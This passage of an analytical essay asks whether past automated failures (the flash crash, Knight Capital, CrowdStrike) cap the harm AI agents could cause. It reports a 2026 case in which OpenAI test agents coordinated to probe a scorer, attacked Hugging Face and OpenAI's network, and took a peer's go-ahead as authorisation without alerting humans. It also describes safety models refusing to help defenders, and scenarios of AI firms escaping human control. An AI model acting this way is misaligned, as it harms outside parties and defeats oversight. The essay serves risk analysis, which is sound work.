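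Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding much at once. They soon began trading the contracts among themselves. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This raised trading volume, so the fund company's program sold faster, although hardly anyone wanted to keep the contracts.

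At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's computers automatically stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. In that time programs could cancel or replace their orders, but a person could hardly make a decision. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose.

The pause covered only the futures contract. Many firms had set their programs to stop trading when prices moved strangely, which was sensible for each firm but left few buyers for individual shares. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. Most prices had recovered by 3:00 p.m., and the exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades. People who had sold at low but less extreme prices had to accept their losses. The Dow Jones index was down about 9% at its lowest and closed about 3% down.

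The futures exchange disputed the regulators' emphasis on one seller in the 2010 flash crash, noting that the company's sales were less than 9% of trading while they lasted. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and he pleaded guilty the following year. How much his orders contributed to the crash is still uncertain. If they contributed a lot, he was partly responsible for the best-known example of a crash without a culprit.

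Regulators responded by adding automatic pauses for individual shares. On 24 August 2015, when prices fell sharply at the opening, those pauses halted trading nearly 1,300 times. Many of the halts affected funds that hold baskets of shares. Traders struggled to value these funds while trading in them kept stopping, which shows that an automatic stop designed for one failure can make another worse.

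### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of American shares. Before the market opened on 1 August 2012, its technicians had installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges, but had missed the eighth. On that server, an instruction meant for the new software activated a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function no longer received the signal that an order was complete, so it kept trading.

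The SEC found that Knight's system made more than four million trades in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it did not own. Closing these positions cost it more than $460 million.

Knight's staff had two chances to limit the damage. Before trading began, the company's computers sent them 97 emails mentioning the error, but nobody acted on them. Once trading went wrong, staff suspected the new software and removed it from the seven servers that were working properly. This activated the old function on those servers too, spreading the fault from one server to all eight.

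The failure moved the prices of dozens of shares, but no other large firm collapsed. Investors put $400 million into Knight within a week, and a rival acquired it the next year. Much of Knight's $460 million loss went to the traders on the other side of its trades, so the economy as a whole lost much less. When a hospital or a power grid fails, its users' losses are not offset by gains to others.

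### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside the operating system, where a fault can stop the whole computer. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent its customers' Windows machines a faulty update that made them crash, and crash again at each restart. CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but by then the update had disabled about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft's estimate.

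None of these machines infected another. In cascade terms, the branching factor was close to zero. The failure was a common shock that reached about 109,000 machines a minute on average. Computers running macOS or Linux were unaffected, as were Windows machines that were switched off until the company withdrew the update.

CrowdStrike's quick correction did little for machines that had already crashed, because they could not stay on long enough to download it reliably. Somebody usually had to start each one in a special mode and delete the faulty file, often after finding a long key to unlock the disk. At 15 minutes per machine, the repair would have taken about two million hours of work. CrowdStrike's chief executive said that more than 97% of the affected software was running again by 25 July. Similarly, one software update can correct a million AI agents at once only if they can still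 receive it.

Parametrix, which insures against computer outages, estimated that the failure cost the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, about $5.4 billion. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights. Researchers who monitored American hospitals' networks found signs of disruption at 759 hospitals. Cost estimates do not cover harm to patients.

### OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face

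The three earlier failures involved programs with fixed rules. In July 2026, agents running on language models found one another, adopted a common aim and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had told them to. The attack is therefore the closest real example of an emergent agent failure, although some agents became coordinators during it and assigned work to others.

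Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the incident at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traces it to a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must use a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks from 7 July and meant each to work alone.

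Many of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed were among those 198. On 8 July, an agent stuck on one of them asked for help in a shared service that the agents used to install software. Others found the message and replied. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted messages, so the number had doubled about every half hour. Over the next three hours the number rose only to 76. It grew again when OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

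Within hours of the first message, the agents had found a shortcut to the right answers. But they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, and hundreds of them spent days trying to find out how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed at once. Some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others.

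### How almost every active agent joined

The agents turned to Hugging Face to look for records that would show how the scorer worked. On 11 July, after one agent showed that an attack could succeed, the share of active agents taking part rose from about 20% to more than 90% within hours. The message board had 533 active agents during this period, and about 700 agents took part in all.

In their reasoning, the agents often described the attack as outside their task. One justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues used AI to sort the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer, 25 as assigned by another agent and 21 as wanting to help other agents. The researchers did not have time to check this analysis closely.

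The 90% figure applies only to agents that had already found the message board. OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, so the 700 attackers were at most 3.5% of the total. The rest may have had solvable tasks, run out of time or never noticed the board, and nobody knows how many would have joined if they had seen it. It appears that most agents did not join the attack, but that nearly all of those that met other agents with the same problem behaved the same way.

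About 95% of the attackers ran on a single internal research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released to the public. The investigators' main set of records includes 1,074 agents on the internal model and 122 on GPT-5.6 Sol that used the message board. If 5% of the 700 attackers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, about 29% of its agents on the board joined the attack, compared with about 62% of the internal model's. The gap may only reflect when or how long each group ran. If it reflects a difference between the models, a more varied mix of models would have produced a smaller attack, though a second model from the same developer did not prevent one.

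In this incident, the effect of a shared model cannot be separated from the effects of shared tasks and mutual persuasion. The sudden rise on 11 July suggests that persuasion, or at least news of success, mattered. An exchange that OpenAI describes also suggests this. One agent had paused because attacking an outside company seemed wrong, and another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued.

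### What the agents corrected and what they did not

The agents corrected one another when a mistake threatened their common project. After one agent's experiment ended its own run, others warned everyone within minutes not to repeat it. They also disproved one another's theories about why their systems sometimes restarted. When an agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another objected that this would be manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea.

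Very few agents applied the same scrutiny to the attack itself. Some refused to take part, and one avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk but kept using access it should not have had. A search of all the records found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 0.25% chance of raising the alarm, there would have been only about a 5% chance that none did. The true chance per agent was therefore probably below 0.25%, unless the search missed some attempts.

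Part of the explanation may be that the agents had no clear channel for reporting problems. One agent noted that it had no user to notify, and others reasoned that reporting was not part of their task. Such a channel might have produced a few alarms, and one could have been enough. But the agents came mostly from one model, so 1,200 of them may have provided little more scrutiny than a handful. Discussion in laboratory committees similarly tended to confirm mistakes that most members already shared.

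### How the attack ended

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at once. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended their runs, but do not know why. By then the attack had yielded little that helped with the scorer, and interest in it was falling. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, after about two and a half days of activity inside its systems.

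OpenAI's supervision did not end the attack. From 13 to 19 July, agents attacked OpenAI's internal network and gained full control of a research cluster. Staff began stopping the runs only after a security alert on 19 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the access its agents had used and found that it had already been cancelled.

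An early warning came on 12 May, 68 days before the alert, when an agent first left a message for others. A team at OpenAI noticed such messages in late May, but staff handling a related security problem in early July did not know what the messages meant. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents were already looking for weaknesses in Hugging Face in May. OpenAI says its systems for monitoring agents' reasoning would have caught the activity more than a day before the breach, but it was not using them on these tests.

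Hugging Face was quicker, partly because it used AI to detect the intrusion and analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the analysis took hours instead of days. The first models it tried refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it had to switch to a model it could run on its own computers. Defenders who rely on the same few commercial models could all be refused help during an emergency.

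The loss was small. Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and found no evidence of tampering with the models it offers to the public. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later account that the only customer content accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected to the test. Its co-founder Thomas Wolf said no critical data was stolen, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*. Hugging Face had to rebuild some of its systems. OpenAI paused part of its training and reported significant cost and delays to its research.

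### The limits of the investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and mostly studied events between 7 and 13 July. Their scope excluded the earlier messages and the later attack on OpenAI's network. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except in cases they point out. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of computing credit. They also acknowledge worrying about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future.

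The investigators estimate that their records cover a little over 90% of the relevant activity. They could not run the internal model, so they could not test how it would have behaved in other conditions. They also did not examine whether the agents would have been willing to do more serious harm, the most important question for setting an upper bound.

The records were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose records they were reading. The investigators could not rule out deliberate deception. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* quotes a researcher who jokingly called the process a "slop-vestigation". The totals for agents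 and messages are probably more reliable than the accounts of motives, since counting requires less judgement.

### Why the losses stayed small

A defender of the upper-bound argument can point out that all four failures ended quickly and that people repaired most of the damage. The costliest, the CrowdStrike failure, cost the largest American companies about 0.02% of a year's American output. The banking crisis that began in 2007 cost 30%, more than a thousand times as much. OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards for its tests. When it repeated them with the settings of its public product, its models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold.

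These are good reasons to expect the next failure of this kind to be small too, but weaker reasons to believe there is an upper limit on the harm, because each stop worked on only part of the failure.

| Failure | Time until the stop | What the stop left untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash | About 13 minutes after the large sale began | Individual shares, many of which went on falling |
| Knight Capital | 45 minutes | Billions of dollars of unwanted trades |
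| CrowdStrike | 78 minutes | 8.5 million crashed machines |
| Attack on Hugging Face | About two and a half days | Agents that attacked OpenAI's own network for six more days |

The damage that remained after each system was stopped was tolerable for reasons specific to each case. Exchanges could cancel trades, investors could refinance a single firm, and staff could reach the crashed machines because roads, phones and power still worked. The attack on Hugging Face did little harm mainly because the agents were seeking information about a test. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Agents with the same abilities and a more harmful aim could have done far more damage in two and a half days. They might also have tried harder to hide from people, which these agents rarely seemed concerned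 about.

Because the agents were similar, the same behavior could also spread through a much larger population. This population was small and only a few days old, yet nearly all of its active members joined in after a few had started. If the same thing happened among a million agents working for thousands of companies, no single operator could stop all of them, and the number involved would no longer depend on how many tests one laboratory ran.

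The response to this incident may make a repeat less likely. OpenAI now expects staff to pause a run within 30 minutes of the most severe alerts unless they can show the alert is false. But California's attorney general sued the company on 16 November 2026, alleging that a further escape on 20 September continued for two hours after OpenAI detected it. No court has tested the allegations, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

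The complaint also says that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, although it had made only 27 public. Most were probably minor. If the figure is right, the public record omits most of the mild cases, and an estimate based on the famous ones would exaggerate how severe a typical incident is. But the figure also implies that such incidents are frequent. If each had a 1% chance of leading to a disaster, there would still be a 45% chance of seeing none in 80 incidents, and a 55% chance of seeing at least one in the next 80.

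## Scenarios and expert judgement of losses beyond precedent

No automated failure observed so far has caused nearly as much harm as the worst crises on record. People who think AI agents could do more harm than any past crisis therefore rely on scenarios of how that might happen, and on the judgement of experts and officials about how likely or worrying it is.

### Firms that no longer need people

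The AI researcher Andrew Critch set out one such scenario in his 2021 post on multipolar failure, a disaster that many separate agents bring about together. He calls it the production web, and it develops in stages:

1. Companies adopt AI management assistants, which developers have trained to run businesses productively.
2. The most automated companies negotiate and close deals faster than their rivals, so they win business from companies that people still run.
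3. Automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities trade more and more with one another. Together with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, they form a web that needs nothing from companies outside it.
4. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them.
5. People realise that the companies are pursuing the wrong goals. By then the companies' facilities are everywhere, well defended and tied up with basic needs, so nobody can stop them.
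6. The companies gradually use up things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive.

Critch blames competitive pressure to produce. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, because it would lead to much the same result whichever companies took part. If one board refused to automate, a competitor would take its customers.

In this scenario, nothing crashes until very late and output grows for most of the time, so economists who looked for a fall in output, as Barro and Ursúa did, would find no crisis. The usual remedies would also be missing. Banks and power grids restarted after past failures because the people who ran them wanted to serve customers again, but by stage 5 nobody with that aim controls the companies.

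### Whether the companies have to be misaligned

Commenters on the post objected that the story depends on misaligned AI, meaning AI that does not pursue what its owners want, and that bad interactions alone would not produce it. If each company's AI chief executive wanted what the shareholders want, the company would still automate, join the web and produce about as efficiently as its rivals. But it would use the proceeds for things shareholders value, and would tell its board if it saw the economy heading for disaster. If food or oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as to secure steel. One commenter asked Critch which decision an aligned chief executive would make differently as its company stopped benefiting people, and noted that his argument seems to apply equally to people, who have traded and competed for centuries and still mostly produce things people want.

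Critch replied that the chief executives could be highly aligned and the disaster could still happen. At first, each one consults its board regularly. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to act without consulting it, even if the chief executive warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they cannot reach an agreement, and competition law may prevent one. Critch also treats alignment as a matter of degree. Even 0.9999 becomes practically zero when multiplied by itself a million times.

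That multiplication assumes that small errors build up and nobody corrects them. If a board corrected the accumulated errors after every thousand decisions, the match would never fall below 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. The argument therefore depends on how much a company loses by keeping its board meetings.

If a company that reinvests all its profits grows by 10% a year, one that spends 5% of its profits on protecting people's interests grows by 9.5%, and after 50 years it is still about 80% as large as the first. If regular meetings with the board halved a company's growth to 5%, it would be only about a tenth as large. The main critic in the discussion thinks that preserving human values costs very little, as in the 9.5% case. Critch agrees that supporting people would be cheap in the long run, but expects companies that ignore human values to gain a much bigger advantage early on, while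 automation is spreading. Nobody has measured the cost, and it probably differs between a trading firm, where seconds matter, and a builder.

Another commenter suggested that people with aligned AI systems could ask them to design better ways of cooperating. Critch does not rule this out, but he thinks extra researchers would do more good working on bargaining between companies than on alignment. Technology companies already have a commercial reason to make their systems do what the companies want, while no company has a comparable reason to solve a problem it shares with its competitors.

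The objection is right that the production web is not a pure case of emergent agent failure. If the AI chief executives are misaligned to begin with, their interaction spreads and speeds up a fault that each already has. The objection is weaker as a defence of the upper bound, because the harm at stage 6 is the same whether it began with faulty companies or with boards that could not agree.

### Influence lost a little at a time

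Jan Kulveit and colleagues made a related argument in a 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment. As *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* summarises it, power is spread among many people today because economies, governments and cultures need human labour, thought and consent. Workers can strike, customers can shop elsewhere, and voters can remove a government. These checks on power may weaken if AI can replace people in each role. For example, a government that raised most of its revenue from automated companies would lose little money in a general strike.

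The Bengal famine partly supports this argument, because relief went first to workers the war effort needed. But being useful to an employer is only one source of influence. Retired people have a great deal of political power in most democracies because they vote.

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegating decisions to AI does not by itself permanently disempower people. People may keep the right to overrule a system, the means to replace it, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Permanent loss requires all of these to stop working. Past losses of political freedom have usually been reversible because rulers needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers, who could withdraw it. If automated systems did those jobs, past reversals would be a less reliable guide to future ones.

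### Harms that make one another worse

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes a route to catastrophe in which no AI takes over. A polycrisis is a set of crises that together do more damage than they would separately. Bales assumes that many people and institutions continue to share power, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI agent pursues a goal without limit. He proposes that AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm, that these harms will interact to make the total much greater than their sum, and that the total could destroy humanity's long-term potential.

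The harms he lists include cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, biological weapons, accidents and falling wages. Some have precedents of modest size. The WannaCry attack on Britain's National Health Service cost £92 million, and a thousand attacks like it would cost about 3% of Britain's annual output. Accidents could also get worse even if AI made fewer mistakes than people, because one mistake could bring down an entire closely connected system.

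Interaction matters to the argument because it can make losses grow faster than the number of harms. Suppose that each harm costs 1% of output, and that each pair of harms costs a further 0.5% because the two make each other worse. Six harms form 15 pairs, so the total loss is 6% + 7.5%, or 13.5%. Twelve harms form 66 pairs, so the total is 12% + 33%, or 45%, more than three times as much.

However, some harms offset others. Surveillance that invades people's privacy might also catch a group that is building a biological weapon. If pairs of harms were as likely to offset each other as to make each other worse, the interactions would cancel out on average and the total would equal the sum of the individual harms. Bales claims only that a catastrophic polycrisis is plausible enough to study, just as NASA studies how a mission might fail without predicting that it will. He deliberately focuses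 on cases where things go badly and sets aside the possibility that AI will help defenders more than attackers. He therefore does not estimate how likely a polycrisis is.

*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) connects research on systemic crises with research on disasters that kill about a tenth of humanity or more. Researchers who study how risk emerges from the global system usually consider smaller catastrophes, while early work on the largest disasters focused on hazards such as asteroids and paid less attention to how societies would respond. Arnscheidt and colleagues argue that much of the risk of global catastrophe comes from hazards and weaknesses that the global system itself produces.

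A 2015 framework by Thomas Homer-Dixon and colleagues argues that global crises become more likely as human activity grows in scale, becomes more closely connected and becomes less diverse. Stress can then build up slowly until something breaks, several stresses can strike at once, or one failure can spread through many systems. Large numbers of AI agents could strengthen all three trends by carrying out more transactions, linking more sectors and running on a few models.

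Other researchers have applied the same framework to the collapse of Bronze Age societies around the eastern Mediterranean more than 3,000 years ago, so the mechanisms do not depend on modern technology. But the two deadliest disasters on Steinhardt's list happened before 1500, and the world has become far more connected since then. Connections also carry food, medicine and warnings. Arnscheidt and colleagues allow for this by describing systems in which some feedbacks stabilise, others destabilise, and the balance can shift suddenly. They offer a way to organise research and do not claim to have a complete model of what causes global catastrophes.

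### Slow adoption and missing steps

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, because organisations have to change how they work before they can use it well and because people adopt it cautiously where mistakes are dangerous. They would rather make society resilient to many kinds of shock than try to prevent one particular scenario.

Slow adoption limits harm because an agent with no role in a hospital cannot disrupt it by making a mistake at work, and because the first serious failures will probably happen while few people depend on agents. Slow adoption gives less protection against agents that harm an organization from outside. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, and the company had not chosen to use them. The production web and gradual disempowerment could also happen under slow adoption, since both could take decades. The extra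 time would help only if people used it to keep alternatives working.

Sienicki and Sienicki ask for more detail than most scenarios provide. Their example of a path to extinction or permanent collapse has six transitions: a hazardous process causes real effects, these spread widely, efforts to intervene fail, the result becomes a catastrophe for civilisation as a whole, recovery fails, and the loss is permanent. They decline to estimate probabilities, but the chance of the whole path depends heavily on the chance of each step. If each transition had a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole path would have a chance of about 1.6%. At 90% each it would be 53%, and at 10% each it would be one in a million.

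These probabilities have to take account of the earlier steps. A failure that disabled telephone networks would spread further and make intervention harder, which might raise the chance of a later step from 50% to 90%. There may also be more than one path. Ten independent paths with a 1.6% chance each would give a combined chance of about 15%.

The table applies this test to the three scenarios. The last column is a judgement about where the evidence is weakest.

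| Scenario | What drives it | Step with the least support |
|---|---|---|
| Production web (Critch) | Competition rewards companies that drop human checks | People notice the problem and still cannot stop the companies |
| Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | Institutions stop needing people | People lose every means of regaining influence |
| Polycrisis (Bales) | Separate harms make one another worse | The combined harm becomes permanent |

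All three are weakest near the end, where a severe loss becomes an irreversible one. That is a good reason to doubt confident predictions of extinction, but an agent failure could exceed every past crisis without reaching that point. This would take only the first four transitions, which have a 6% chance of all occurring if each has a 50% chance. Someone who rejects every extinction scenario can therefore still reject the argument that past crises set an upper bound on the harm.

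### How 272 experts rated the risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports an attempt to quantify such judgements using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts took part in up to three rounds, and 214 completed all three. The study covered 24 kinds of AI risk, one of which was multi-agent risks, defined to include conflict, collusion and cascading failures.

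Experts rated severity only in areas where they claimed expertise, and 109 of them claimed it for multi-agent risks. For each risk they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the following five years. The highest level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an equivalent harm such as the worldwide collapse of democracy.

If companies and governments add no new safeguards, the panel's average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or designing weapons. With practical, cost-effective precautions, the average was still at least 5% for every risk, but above 10% for only five. Multi-agent risks were not among those five, so their average was between 5% and about 10%. They were also not among the five most severe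 risks without new safeguards.

The experts pictured the danger differently. One feared that people would lose track of millions of agents while depending on them too heavily to switch them off, and compared this to "releasing a virus or invasive species". Another worried less about a single superhuman system than about many agents that coordinate faster than people can intervene. A third, commenting on misaligned AI, also expected an ecosystem of many narrow agents, but thought it would produce many smaller failures and make an all-or-nothing outcome less likely.

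A catastrophe as the panel defined it could fall far short of the worst past crises. The panel's threshold for deaths was a million, and the Bengal famine killed two to three times as many. A loss of $100 billion is about 0.3% of annual US output, whereas the American banking crisis that began in 2007 cost 30%. Suppose the panel is right about multi-agent risks and every catastrophe it had in mind would kill at least a million people. If deaths followed the pattern Steinhardt found, in which a disaster ten times as deadly is a tenth as likely, one in 15 of these catastrophes would kill at least 15 million, the lowest estimate for China's famine of 1959–61. The chance of an agent failure that deadly by 2030 would then be between 0.3% and 0.7%. Steinhardt's pattern may not hold for AI agents, but the calculation shows that the panel's figure is far from an estimate of the chance of unprecedented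 harm.

Slow, thinly spread losses could also cross the financial threshold. One expert thought it would be hard to keep the costs of biased AI decisions below $20 billion a year. At that rate, losses would reach $100 billion in five years without a crisis.

The panel may also have been too pessimistic. Its members were specialists in AI risk with no record of accurate forecasting, and some had put themselves forward. The researchers acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than experienced forecasters do. They describe their results as within a factor of ten of estimates on forecasting platforms, so a panel figure of 5% could correspond to a platform figure as low as 0.5%.

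The panel's forecasts can be checked fairly soon. Without new safeguards, it gave 18 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by September 2030, and six others more than a 5% chance. Averages add up even when risks are correlated, so these forecasts imply an average of at least 2.1 catastrophes by then. One event could count under several risks, though, as an engineered disease might under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If nothing comparable has happened by that date, that would be some evidence that the panel overestimated the danger or that safeguards worked.

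### Warnings from financial authorities

The G20 governments created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) after the 2008 crisis to watch for risks that could spread across borders. In a letter published in August 2026, its chair, Andrew Bailey, told G20 finance ministers and central bank governors that advanced AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyberattacks and undermine confidence throughout financial markets (FSB, 2026). He also warned of a sharp fall in asset prices. An accompanying press release mentions investors' growing use of borrowed money, which could amplify such a fall when combined with high valuations and optimism about AI.

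Martin (2026) reports in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* that Bailey asked firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". He was also concerned that the financial system relies on a few outside suppliers, and wanted firms to be able to rebuild their critical systems from empty machines. The disruption he described closely matches a common shock in a monoculture, but he was thinking mainly of cyberattacks, which usually have a culprit.

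Britain's National Risk Register includes a worst-case scenario for such an attack, in which attackers overwrite financial firms' data and restoring the systems could take years. If people stopped trusting their account balances, they might withdraw their money in large numbers. A bank run normally ends when a central bank lends enough cash, but cash would not restore the records of how much each customer was owed, so the harm could continue even after the kind of lending that ended earlier runs.

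Officials write warnings like these to make firms prepare, so they stress severe cases. They also see confidential information from banks and regulators, so their concern may be better informed than an outsider's. But the FSB's summary of the letter gives no probability or cost for a systemic cyberattack, and Martin reports that attackers had not yet widely exploited the software flaws that companies have recently disclosed and fixed.

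In the Federal Reserve survey, 87% of contacts named AI as a salient risk. This figure is even harder to translate into losses because it doesn't measure how much harm they expect. A contact who fears a mild fall in technology shares counts as much as one who fears the collapse of the banking system.
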